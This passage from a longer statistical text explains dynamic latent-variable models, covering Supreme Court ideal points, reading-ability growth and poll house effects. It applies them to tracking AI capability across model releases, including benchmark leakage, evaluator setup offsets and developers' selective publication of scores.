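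Martin and Quinn print 95% credible intervals for a simpler version of the model, in which positions never change. White's runs from 0.34 to 0.50, Thomas's from 3.11 to 4.85 and Douglas's from −7.88 to −5.51. The intervals are narrowest for moderates because more cases divide the Court near its middle. Blackmun's narrow interval, from −0.12 to 0.04, describes his career average, though the dynamic model shows him moving from one side of the centre to the other. The dynamic model's estimates are almost always more precise than those from a model that treats every term separately. Martin and Quinn plot them with bands of two standard deviations on either side.

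The evidence that justices moved does not depend entirely on the choice of W. Several justices still show clear trends when W is 0.01, although the trends become fairly flat near 0.001. The dynamic model fits only slightly better than the constant model, classifying 76% of votes correctly compared with 74%. Guessing "reverse" in every case would be right 63% of the time. Martin and Quinn measured accuracy on the same votes they used to fit the models, which favours the more flexible dynamic model.

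Later work with longer records found even more movement. In *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, Martin and Quinn (2007) reported significant change for 14 of 16 justices with completed careers of at least ten terms. Epstein and colleagues, using the terms from 1937 to 2005, found drift in 22 of 26 long-serving justices. Findings about individual justices are less certain. In 2002 Martin and Quinn found a trend for Thomas but none for Warren, Clark or Powell. Epstein and colleagues found that Warren, Clark and Powell moved left and that Thomas was among the four who did not drift.

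### Linking terms that share no cases

Earl Warren left the Court in 1969 and Antonin Scalia joined it in 1986, so they never voted on the same case. William Brennan served with both. Epstein and colleagues use this overlap to explain how the model puts Warren and Scalia on the same scale.

Returning justices link each term's scale to the next. The random-walk prior places each of them near their position from the previous term, so their votes help locate the cut points of the new cases. Those cut points then help locate any newcomer who voted on the same cases. By the following term, the newcomer is a returning justice and helps link the scales too. The model estimates all the positions and cut points jointly, so later votes also revise the estimates of earlier positions.

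Returning justices are imperfect anchors because each may have moved. If nine justices move independently, their movements partly cancel out, and their average typically changes by only about 0.1 units in a term, a third of the change for one justice. The scale then stays fairly steady even as individual justices move. If they all move in the same direction, the average moves with them.

### When the whole Court seems to move

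Moving every justice and every cut point one unit to the right doesn't change the probability of any vote, just as adding 5 to every capability and difficulty didn't change any predicted score. So we cannot tell from the votes, however many there are, whether the justices and the cut points have all moved right by the same amount or neither has moved.

Blackmun told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, and maintained that the Court had moved instead. The scores are strong evidence that he moved relative to his colleagues, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap came from his movement and how much from theirs.

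Only the priors distinguish a common shift in the justices from a shift in the cases. Epstein and colleagues explain that when all the justices move equally, the method attributes the movement to the cases. The random-walk prior supports that interpretation, since it makes nine simultaneous moves in one direction improbable. But the model also assumes that the case parameters in every term come from the same distribution, which supports a shift in the justices instead.

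A rough calculation shows how the two assumptions compete. Suppose the justices stay where they are while the cut points move one unit to the left and remain there. There are nine justices and 70 cases per term, and the slopes are typically 1 or −1. Let s be the share of the change that the analyst's model wrongly assigns to the justices. Their moves reduce the log of the prior probability by 9s²/(2 × 0.1) = 45s². The remaining change in the cases reduces it by 70(1 − s)²/2 = 35(1 − s)² for every term that the change lasts. After n terms the most probable share is:

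s = 35n / (45 + 35n)

The model attributes 44% of the shift to the justices after one term and 80% after five. It would therefore attribute a brief change in the caseload mostly to the cases, but a lasting change would make the justices appear to have moved right.

*Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) makes the same objection with a real example. Martin and Quinn's scores suggest that the Court swung sharply right in the early 1970s and was at its most conservative around the time it legalised abortion and struck down existing death penalty laws. Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 1970* lists a median score of 0.94 for the 1972 term, when the Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, and a score of 1.44 for Blackmun, who wrote the *Roe* opinion. Bailey argues that the Court did move right but remained fairly liberal, and looked conservative because its caseload was very liberal.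 The Court almost certainly moved right to some degree, since Nixon had filled four of its nine seats by the start of 1972. But those four replacements also left fewer returning justices to link scores across terms.

### Bailey's bridging observations

Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, proposed connecting different periods and institutions with bridging observations, which are positions that people take on questions from another time or institution. The Monkey Cage's *The Ideologies of Supreme Court Justices and Presidents* (2010) gives as examples Justice Thomas's view that the Court had wrongly decided *Roe* and President Obama's criticism of the Court's *Citizens United* ruling.

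Thomas joined the Court 18 years after *Roe*. If the analyst treats his statement as a vote on that case, he and the justices of 1973 have answered the same question. The cut point of *Roe* then ties the scale in Thomas's era to the scale in theirs, without relying on a chain of colleagues whose views may all have shifted.

Bailey also uses the logical order of some questions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the 1964 act, so its cut point should lie further left. A constraint like this can show that the questions changed even if nobody answered both. By 2021, Bailey had coded such relationships for 360 Supreme Court cases and 277 votes in Congress. The data also included 2,380 positions that justices had taken on earlier cases and 42,415 that members of Congress had taken on Supreme Court cases.

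The justices' own bridges amount to less than 3% of their 84,115 votes in the data. Even a few bridges can help a great deal if they are sound, because a common shift adds only one unknown for each term. But justices choose which old cases to discuss, and they may speak up mainly when they disagree strongly. The question may also have changed. In 1973 the justices had to decide whether the Constitution protected a right to abortion, whereas a later justice had to consider a precedent that people had relied on for years. And the ordering of cases depends on the researcher's reading of them.

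Bailey says that his scores and Martin and Quinn's correlate reasonably highly and often lead to similar conclusions. Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of cases, since Bailey concentrates on race, crime and cultural issues. The choice between the two sets of scores probably matters little for ranking the justices within a term. Bailey's objection is serious, however, when the claim is that the whole Court was more conservative in one decade than in another, and bridges are better evidence for that than assuming that the distribution of cases stayed the same.

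Martin and Quinn, who created the original scores, emphasise limitations other than comparability over time. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) lists three: using scores based on votes to explain votes is circular, judges may vote strategically, and one dimension may not be enough. It also stresses that the model cannot identify what its dimension represents. In Norway, for example, researchers found that judges' estimated positions reflected how far they deferred to the government, not whether they leaned left or right. *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points* criticises researchers for discarding the case parameters and shows that an extended version of Martin and Quinn's model changes the positions of justices and of the Court's median. Those parameters are worth examining for anyone who suspects a change in the caseload.

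### Old tests and new models

Justices who stay on the Court link one period's cases to the next. In AI evaluation, the links have to come mainly from the tests, because benchmarks can last for years, while evaluators usually test a release around its launch and move on when its successor arrives. A benchmark that evaluators run on both old and new models links their scores, much as Brennan links Warren's and Scalia's because he served with both.

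A fixed set of questions can't change the way Brennan's views could, but its effective difficulty can still fall if the questions leak into the training data of later models. When several developers train on the same leaked questions, their scores on that benchmark rise together, and an analyst who relies on it alone will mistake the leak for a general rise in capability. It is safer to link releases through several benchmarks with different histories, just as it is safer to rely on several returning justices than on one.

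Evaluators can also create persistent test-takers by running an old release on new benchmarks. A saved model with unchanged weights, the numbers set by training, has a W of zero, unlike any justice. The comparison is fair only if the test setup also stays the same. Evaluators can run an old model only while they have access to it, and a very weak one may fail every question on a new test, which would reveal little about the test's difficulty.

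Without shared tests or old models to rerun, only the state equation links releases to a common scale. That link is weak for AI because successive releases are different systems, not the same person a year older. If release 4 in the earlier example had taken only a new test of unknown difficulty that no other model had taken, its estimated gain would have been the drift the analyst assumed.

A common shift also matters more for AI. Political scientists can learn much about individual justices without knowing whether the whole Court has moved, but many users of a capability index mainly want to measure simultaneous improvement across all developers. Evaluators replace easy tests with harder ones as models improve, so Martin and Quinn's assumption about cases, which here would give each year's tests the same average difficulty, would hide much of the progress. It is better to let difficulty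 rise over time and estimate the increase from old models' scores on the new tests.

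## Schoolchildren's reading: growth measured by irregular tests

*Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) tracks individual children's reading ability through tests taken at irregular intervals in an online reading programme in Mississippi. The programme kept asking new questions, just as the Supreme Court keeps hearing new cases. The justices' votes cannot show whether the justices or the cases have shifted, but the programme's operators had an estimate of each text's difficulty before any child read it, and the study used those estimates to track ability. Its state-space model, fitted with FFBS, separates lasting growth from good and bad days.

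### The children and the questions

The programme belonged to MetaMetrics, a reading-measurement company that employed Burdick and helped to fund the research. In one school district, 1,983 students used the programme between 2007 and 2009. At each session, a student chose an article from a list matched to their estimated ability. The software blanked out random words, and the student filled each gap from four options.

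Wang and colleagues analysed 25 of these students, 18 of them in second grade. Each student took between 60 and 304 tests, on 50 to 100 different days. Each test had between 2 and 25 questions. Students' longest breaks between test days ranged from 45 to 219 days.

The software chose new gaps each time, so two students almost never answered the same question, and the researchers could not estimate a question's difficulty from the answers. They used the article's Lexile measure instead, which MetaMetrics calculates from text features such as sentence length and word frequency. They assumed that the difficulties of an article's questions vary around that measure with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits. A logit is the unit of the item response curve, and a student whose ability is one logit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

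Most of the evidence for the Lexile formula comes from MetaMetrics, the company that sells it. Its *Technical Manual* (2022) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between calculated and observed difficulty for 1,780 questions from nine reading tests, excluding poems, recipes and lists, which the formula did not fit. In another study, 3,026 students answered 200 questions, and the correlation was 0.92 with a typical error of 178 Lexiles, or about one logit. Errors of that size matter little if they are random and a student answers hundreds of questions. The company's *Background on Empirical Validation of Text Complexity* (2018) describes question difficulties that spanned 471 Lexiles but barely affected the estimates of readers' ability.

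Calibrating the texts in advance also removes much of the ambiguity about common shifts. If every student improves at once and starts to succeed on harder texts, the analyst can't attribute this to easier texts, because the difficulties are fixed. Errors in the formula can still distort the estimates. If it underestimates the difficulty of advanced articles, for example, students will seem to stop improving when they reach them.

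### Growth and the time between tests

The state equation for one student is:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + c(1 − ρθₜ₋₁)Δ⁺ₜ + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, WΔₜ)

Here θₜ is the student's ability on test day t, Δₜ is the number of days since the previous test day, and c is the student's own growth rate, which the prior restricts to positive values. The factor 1 − ρθₜ₋₁ slows growth as ability rises. Wang and colleagues took ρ = 0.118 from earlier MetaMetrics research.

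Δ⁺ₜ is the same gap capped at 14 days, because a student on holiday may not be learning. The variance uses the uncapped gap, so after a long break the model predicts no more growth than after 14 days, but with much more uncertainty.

The table shows the effect for a student with an ability of 1 and an invented growth rate of 0.005 logits per day. The standard deviation of the random change over one day is 0.0612 logits, as estimated from the real data. The last column gives the Kalman gain, assuming a variance of 0.1 for the previous estimate and 0.6 for the new session's measurement of ability.

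| Days since last test | Expected growth | Standard deviation of random change | Chance that ability has fallen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 42% | 0.17 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 39% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 46% | 0.44 |

If a week has passed since the last test, the filter attributes about a sixth of the difference between the new result and its forecast to a real change in ability, compared with nearly half after 100 days. FFBS needs no special treatment for irregular tests because each forecast already accounts for the time since the previous test.

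### Good days and bad days

A standard item response model assumes that, once we know a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, one answer tells us nothing about the next. A tired child may do badly on every question that day, and a child who misunderstands an article may miss several of its questions. Wang and colleagues therefore added two shared disturbances to the observation equation:

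probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty + day effect + test effect)))

The day effect is the same for every question a student answers that day, while the test effect applies only to the questions on one article. Both effects have a mean of zero, and each student has a separate variance for each. The model constrains a student's test effects to sum to zero each day to keep the two effects distinct.

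These disturbances limit how precisely a single session can measure ability. In the simulation described below, the day effects had standard deviations between 0.7 and 1 logit. If a student answered 40 well-matched questions in one day and the answers were independent, the ability estimate would have a standard error of roughly a third of a logit. A day effect with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits raises that to nearly 0.8. Thousands more questions on the same day would not bring it below 0.7, but tests on other days would help, because each day brings a new disturbance.

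For nearly all of the 25 real students, the estimated standard deviations of both effects were well above zero. Treating the answers as independent would therefore have made the intervals too narrow.

### Turning answers into measurements

Wang and colleagues gave each answer a hidden score, positive if right and negative if wrong, as Martin and Quinn did for votes. In Martin and Quinn's model, the errors in those scores are normally distributed, as FFBS requires. The reading model uses the logistic curve to match the Lexile scale, so its errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

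The solution is to give each answer its own error variance. If the sampler draws that variance from a particular distribution and then draws a normal error with that variance, the errors as a whole follow the logistic curve. The match is exact, although *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* describes this step as an approximation.

Suppose a student answers a question correctly, and the sampler's current values are 1 for ability, 0.8 for the article's difficulty, 0.3 for the day effect and −0.1 for the test effect. The hidden score then has a mean of 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4 and must be positive. If the sampler draws 1.5, it adds back the difficulty and removes the two effects:

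1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.1

The filter treats 2.1 as a noisy measurement of ability. The measurement's variance, which includes variation in question difficulty, averages about 3.8. One answer therefore gives little information, but a day with 40 questions gives 40 such measurements.

The state equation needs a small change too, because expected growth depends on current ability. Measuring ability from its ceiling, 1/ρ, turns the equation into a DLM:

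λₜ = gₜλₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where λₜ = θₜ − 1/ρ and gₜ = 1 − cρΔ⁺ₜ

The Gibbs sampler then runs much as it did for the justices, but it updates growth rates, day and test effects, and variances instead of case parameters. Wang and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds and judged by eye that the draws had settled by round 30,000.

### Recovering known trajectories

To test the method, Wang and colleagues simulated ten students who each answered 40 questions on each of 50 test days, spaced about 11 to 40 days apart. The 95% credible intervals contained the true ability 98.3% of the time, so they were slightly wider than necessary. Coverage for individual students ranged from 91% to 100%. Three of the four plotted trajectories had substantial falls. The estimates were biased towards growth at first but followed the falls once the evidence was strong enough.

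The simulation was a favourable test because the researchers fitted the same model that generated the data, and every article's difficulty was within 0.1 logits of the student's true ability. Even so, the process variance, W, was hard to estimate from 20,000 answers and about 500 steps between test days. The true standard deviation of the daily random change was 0.0218, and the estimate was 0.0315, with an interval from 0.0148 to 0.0484. When these figures are squared to give variances, the estimate is about twice the true value, and the top of the interval is more than ten times the bottom.

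The 25 real students supplied about 1,700 steps, and the interval for the same standard deviation ran from 0.0477 to 0.0757, so the top of the range for W was still two and a half times the bottom. Wang and colleagues got even this precision only by assuming that all the students shared one W. They feared separate values would be hard to distinguish from the day effects, especially if a student's tests were evenly spaced.

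*D-BIRD* instead gives each student a separate W and adds a trend shared by the whole class, again with question difficulties known beforehand. Its sampler also draws whole trajectories, though by a matrix method rather than FFBS. In 250 simulations with 150 students, half of whom had much more changeable ability than the rest, its mean squared error was 0.216. A model with one shared W and no common trend had an error of 0.270, partly because it smoothed away real changes in the more changeable students. A model with separate Ws but no common trend had an error of 0.260, and its 95% intervals covered the true values only 90% of the time. The simulated data followed *D-BIRD*'s assumptions, so its lower error is unsurprising, but using one W for very different students probably does reduce accuracy.

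### Estimates at the time and in retrospect

Most of the real students improved overall, but some seemed to lose ability during long breaks. Wang and colleagues suggest these students may have forgotten some of what they had learned or may have been out of practice with the software. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

A teacher choosing tomorrow's article has to rely on filtered estimates, so Wang and colleagues checked how far these were from the smoothed ones. The filtered estimates fluctuated much more. Their mean squared difference from the smoothed estimates was 0.0851, a typical gap of about 0.29 logits. MetaMetrics' existing method, whose estimates stayed closer to earlier results, had a mean squared difference of 0.1311, a typical gap of 0.36 logits.

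This comparison favours the new model. The students' true abilities were unknown, so Wang and colleagues judged the filtered estimates against smoothed estimates from the same model. They also could not estimate W as the data arrived, so the filter used the value from the full record, which gave it some information from later tests. The smoothed estimates rarely fell outside the filtered intervals, which is encouraging but isn't an independent check, because the two share much of their data.

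### From students to releases

A release can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, many more than a student can. But those answers may share one test setup, and its effect, like a day effect, doesn't average out as questions are added. A chain of ten releases also provides only nine steps for estimating W, compared with 1,700 for the students. Analysts could pool several developers' chains, as Wang and colleagues pooled students, but they would have to assume that the developers' progress is equally erratic.

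Calibration is also harder for AI models. The Lexile formula rates a text without reference to the children who will read it, whereas AI researchers often infer difficulty from the scores of the same models they want to measure. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for instance, estimates question difficulty and model ability together from one set of right and wrong answers. Joint estimation is legitimate, and Martin and Quinn also use it for positions and cases, but it lets an error in one estimate distort others. If a faulty setup lowers one release's scores on a benchmark that few other models have taken, the benchmark will look harder than it is, and the other models that took it will look more capable than they are. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulation evidence that reliable estimation is also harder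 when the models' abilities do not follow a normal distribution.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) is closer to the reading programme's method. It first fits the difficulty and slope of each question, then uses those values to estimate a new model's ability, so the new release does not affect the scale used to measure it. However, the calibration still depends on earlier models, and it becomes outdated if the questions leak into later training data. The reading programme largely avoided leaks by generating new questions for every session. AI evaluators could do the same if they could reliably predict a question's difficulty before any model had answered it.

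Of the reading model's assumptions, gradual growth is the least suitable for AI. A child's ability can change more in 100 days than in seven, so the model reasonably lets the variance grow with the time between tests. But an AI developer can release a minor update after six months and a newly trained system two weeks later. In the reading model, an increase of one logit in two weeks would be about four standard deviations above the expected growth. With the filter gain of 0.20 from the table, the first update would raise the ability estimate by only about a fifth of the difference between the observed and predicted results.

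The student would probably take another test within days, and a few more good sessions would correct the estimate. But in a series of AI releases, the next scores usually belong to a different system. Evaluators can compensate by testing the same release several times in independently built setups, because its capability stays fixed while the disturbances change from setup to setup.

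## Election polls: biased sources and selective reporting

A polling firm's errors last longer than a child's bad day in the reading programme, which was over by the next session. A firm that reaches too few supporters of one party in June will probably do so again in September. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) includes these persistent errors in a state-space model of the 2004 Australian election. AI scores need similar treatment because developers, benchmark makers and independent evaluators test models differently. Developers can also choose which results to publish, which is harder to correct for.

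### Five polling firms and one election

Jackman used 66 polls that five firms published between mid-June and the election on 9 October. He tracked the governing Coalition's share of the two-party preferred vote, in which minor-party votes pass to either the Coalition or Labor. The polls' estimates of this share ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the actual results of the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the estimates.

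In the notation of the earlier examples, the model is:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, W)

yᵢ = θₜ + δⱼ + vᵢ, with vᵢ drawn from N(0, Vᵢ)

Here θₜ is the Coalition's support on day t, and yᵢ is the result of poll i, which firm j took on that day. The offset δⱼ, which pollsters call a house effect, is the same for every poll by that firm. Vᵢ is the sampling variance, yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/nᵢ for a poll of nᵢ people. With 1,400 respondents and an even split, the standard deviation is 1.3 points.

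The campaign lasted 114 days, so at least 48 days had no poll. The model handles those days like the untested release in the four-release example. Given W and the offsets, the model is a DLM, so FFBS can draw the states for all 114 days at once. Jackman fitted the model by Gibbs sampling and cites Carter and Kohn's 1994 paper among the sources for his approach.

Finally, he fixed θ on election day at the actual result, 52.74%. The estimated offsets, in percentage points, were:

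| Firm | Interviews | Offset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | 0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 |
| Average of the five | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 |

A negative offset means that the firm underestimated the Coalition. After correcting for the offsets, Jackman put the Coalition at 50.6% on the day the government announced the election, with a 97.7% probability that it gained support from then on. In the second-to-last week, the 95% intervals were at most 3.5 points wide, about as precise as polling 3,000 new people every day.

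The model assumes that each firm's offset stays constant, so Jackman asked the firms whether they had changed their methods during the campaign, and they said they had not. When a firm does change its methods, the analyst can let its offset vary over time. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) does this for a pollster that began to include an online sample.

### Why polls cannot reveal their average bias

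We can't detect a common shift from the polls, just as we can't from the justices' votes. The model predicts the same polls if we add three points to the Coalition's support on every day and subtract three from every firm's offset. We can learn from the polls that Roy Morgan's figures run about five points below Galaxy's, but not which firm is closer to the truth or whether both are wrong. More polls from the same firms would make our estimates of the differences between them more precise, but the common level would remain just as uncertain.

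Jackman writes that the model "unravels" without the election result. In a version he wrote before the election, he assumed that the firms' errors averaged zero, but the result showed an average offset of −2.8. With that assumption, the model would have put the Coalition at roughly 50% on election day, a dead heat, but the Coalition won comfortably. Pooling the polls makes such an error worse because it narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

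Jackman recommends starting the next campaign's analysis from the offsets estimated in the last one. This is sensible as long as the polling firms keep the same methods.

### Developers, benchmark makers and evaluators

AI releases have no equivalent of an election result to reveal their true capability. The analyst can only choose a reference source, such as one evaluator with a fixed test setup, and measure the other sources' offsets from it. This makes the scale consistent, but the reference source's bias remains in every estimate.

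The harm an offset does depends on which releases each evaluator tests. If one evaluator runs a benchmark on every release with the same harsh setup, the benchmark looks harder than it is, but comparisons between releases are still roughly fair. If each developer tests only its own releases, a generous setup raises the scores of all that developer's releases, and the analyst can't distinguish the offset from greater capability. The gains from one release to the next are still usable as long as the developer's setup stays the same.

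Differences in setup can have large effects on benchmark scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench varied by up to 15 points depending on the scaffold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

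Benchmark makers may also have ties to developers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and that the partnership stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks. An offset cannot correct for that, because scores published under one name would then come from several models with different capabilities.

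### What overlapping scores can show

When two sources run the same benchmark on the same release, the release's capability cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving only the difference between the sources' offsets, plus noise. For example, the developer reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not say which ones, because developers often do not report their prompts or temperature.

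The ten-point gap is compatible with developer and Epoch AI offsets of +10 and 0, 0 and −10, or +15 and +5, respectively. The lower score is not necessarily more accurate. If capability means the best that a release can do with a good setup, a poor prompt also biases the score.

Sources can disagree even about a model that none of them made. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists three scores for Qwen3.5-122B on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA and 89.48 from Li Auto. The contest has 30 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one question. The gap is larger for GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark, where NVIDIA reported 58.29 and the benchmark owner's leaderboard shows 45.34.

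Overlaps are rare, however. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results. Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, and just 180 had scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably noise, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

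Applying an offset from these few overlaps to other scores means assuming the offset is the same for them. That is doubtful if outside evaluators mainly recheck surprising scores. Overlaps also don't reveal errors that the sources share. If benchmark questions have leaked into a release's training data, the developer's and evaluator's scores will both be too high and may agree perfectly.

### Correlated sources in simulated organisations

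Sources with related errors add less information than independent ones, and a copied score adds none. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the comparison models under one setup. A filter that counts a copied score as a new measurement will produce intervals that are too narrow.

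Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, tested a filter that allows for both offsets and correlated errors. The subject was the engineering capability of software organisations, and the data were entirely synthetic. Each simulated organisation had three capabilities. For each one, the filter received a survey score every fourth week and two weekly readings from automatic records of the organisation's work, known as telemetry. Its hidden state included a survey offset for each capability:

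survey score = capability + offset + error

telemetry reading = capability + error

Telemetry serves as the reference, as the election result did for Jackman. Because the filter assumes that telemetry has no offset, it can attribute lasting disagreement to the survey. Ahmad acknowledges that the filter could not distinguish a new bias in the telemetry from a real change in capability.

The errors of the two telemetry readings had standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.40 and a correlation of 0.65. If the errors were independent, the best weighted average would have a standard deviation of 0.24. With the correlation, it is 0.297, so adding the second reading barely improves on using the first alone.

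Ahmad used ten random seeds to simulate populations of 48 organisations over 104 weeks, and observed each population under four conditions, which made forty paired worlds. In the reference setting, 15% of telemetry readings went missing at random. For that setting, the table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) and the share of true values that fell inside the nominal 90% intervals.

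| Method | Error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1261 | 90.3% |
| Full model without the correlation | 0.1300 | 86.2% |
| Telemetry only | 0.1410 | 89.8% |
| Tuned moving average | 0.1452 | 90.0% |
| Survey treated as unbiased | 0.2179 | 63.1% |

Treating the biased survey as unbiased gave much worse estimates than discarding it, but including the survey with an offset for its bias improved the estimates. The full model's advantage is expected because the simulated data largely followed its assumptions and Ahmad gave it separate calibration data for learning the size and correlation of the telemetry errors. Coverage fell to 82.9% when the measurement noise rose partway through and the filter did not account for the change.

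With 60% of the telemetry missing at random, the full model's error rose to 0.1407 and its coverage was 90.5%. In Ahmad's "informative loss" setting, where weaker organisations lost more readings, the error was 0.1339 and the coverage was 90.4%.

That second result offers only limited reassurance for AI. The chance of losing a reading depended on the organisation's true capability and not on the error in the reading, so the remaining readings were still fair measurements. But a developer who sees a score before deciding whether to publish it will tend to publish the ones that error pushed upward.

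### When developers withhold low scores

An invented example shows the effect on a filter. As in the four-release chain, the analyst assumes a drift of 4 and a W of 4. The estimate for release 2 is 146 with a variance of 1, so the forecast for release 3 is 150 with a variance of 5. But release 3 is no improvement, and its true capability is 146. The developer runs four benchmarks, each with V = 5, and gets 143, 145, 147 and 149 on the capability scale.

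| Scores published | Estimate for release 3 | 95% interval | Forecast error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 146.8 | 144.8 to 148.8 | −1.6 |
| Best two | 148.7 | 146.1 to 151.2 | −0.7 |
| Best one | 149.5 | 146.4 to 152.6 | −0.3 |
| None | 150.0 | 145.6 to 154.4 | – |

A release's estimated capability is higher when its developer publishes fewer scores. If the developer publishes only one or two, the interval misses the true value. The estimate is highest when the developer publishes none, because the filter then falls back on the assumed drift.

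Forecast errors are the usual check on the model, but they are misleading here because they shrink as the developer withholds more scores, which makes the model seem to fit better. The published scores also lie closer together, so an analyst who estimated V from their spread would conclude that the benchmarks were unusually precise.

Knowing how many benchmarks the developer ran would help, but developers rarely disclose this. With this much noise, the best two of four scores average about 1.5 points too high, so an analyst who knew that the developer had reported the best two of four could subtract that amount.

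### When missing scores may be ignored

Most missing AI scores are missing for reasons other than selective reporting. A benchmark may not have existed when a release came out, or an evaluator may have reserved an expensive test for releases that did well on a cheaper one. The filter can safely skip these gaps if the model includes the information that explains them, such as the scores on the cheaper test, but it cannot safely skip a score that is missing because of its own value.

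In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) combined the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, each of which used a different set of six benchmarks. Of their 285 models, 98 appeared in both versions, and the rest lacked scores on one whole set. The researchers assumed that, given a model's latent abilities, whether a score is missing does not depend on what the score would have been.

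This is plausible for a leaderboard that runs the same benchmarks on every submission, since nobody can leave out an individual bad result. But Cai and colleagues caution that the overlap between versions cannot rule out bias if the gaps depend on unseen scores on particular benchmarks, a case they leave to future work. The 98 shared models can link the two scales, but they provide no evidence about scores that a developer saw but did not submit.

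*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by developers as common and notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores than developers reported on some benchmarks. In the FAQ for its capabilities index, Epoch AI agrees that developers may pick their best scores and that relying on those alone could bias the index. It therefore runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

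Independent testing works well against selective reporting for recent releases. Of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the index, it runs 13 itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on developers' reports and are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting should mainly affect the early part of the record. Independent testing helps less when developers optimise their models for certain benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges can lead the index to overestimate some models' capabilities.

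One form of selection remains in the index by design. When a release has scores from several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of the release's capability. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would average about 2 points too high. Releases tested in more settings therefore get a small advantage.

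### Modelling the decision to publish

Where independent scores are unavailable, the analyst can try to model the developer's decision. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, uses a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. It has one equation for the score and another for whether anyone gets to see it:

score = expected score + ε, where ε has standard deviation σ

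the developer publishes if g + u is above zero

Here g stands for the known influences on publication, u for the unknown ones, and ρ for the correlation between u and ε. If ρ is zero, the published scores are a fair sample once the known influences are in the model. If ρ is positive, scores with lucky errors are more likely to appear, and the average published score is too high by:

ρ × σ × φ(g)/Φ(g)

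where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area below it, which is also the share of scores that the developer publishes. Suppose σ is 3 points and ρ is 0.5. If the developer publishes half of its scores, they are 1.2 points too high on average. If it publishes one in six, they are 2.2 points too high.

To use this correction, the analyst needs a list of the scores that the developer could have published, including those it withheld. The method also assumes that u and ε are jointly normal. Most importantly, it needs a variable that affects publication but not the score. Without one, the analyst can distinguish a developer that hides bad results from one whose models are good only by relying on the assumed shape of the distribution.

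In Howe's simulations with ρ at 0.9, an ordinary method's 90% intervals covered the true values only 64.4% of the time in the regions where data were least likely to appear. Heckman's two-step method raised coverage to 88.9% with a suitable variable, but lowered it to 40.3% without one. Howe then fitted the model to public tables of benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from research papers. No suitable variable was available, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The remaining estimates differed in sign, with ρ at 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation.

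Howe suggests that conference page limits or dataset release dates could serve as the missing variable. Page limits are of little use for developers who announce results on their own websites. Release dates are more promising, because a developer cannot report results on a benchmark released after the announcement. But newer benchmarks also tend to be harder, so the model would have to estimate difficulty separately. An analyst who has neither variable can still set ρ to several plausible values and report how much the capability estimates change.

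## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a capability scale without a model of time

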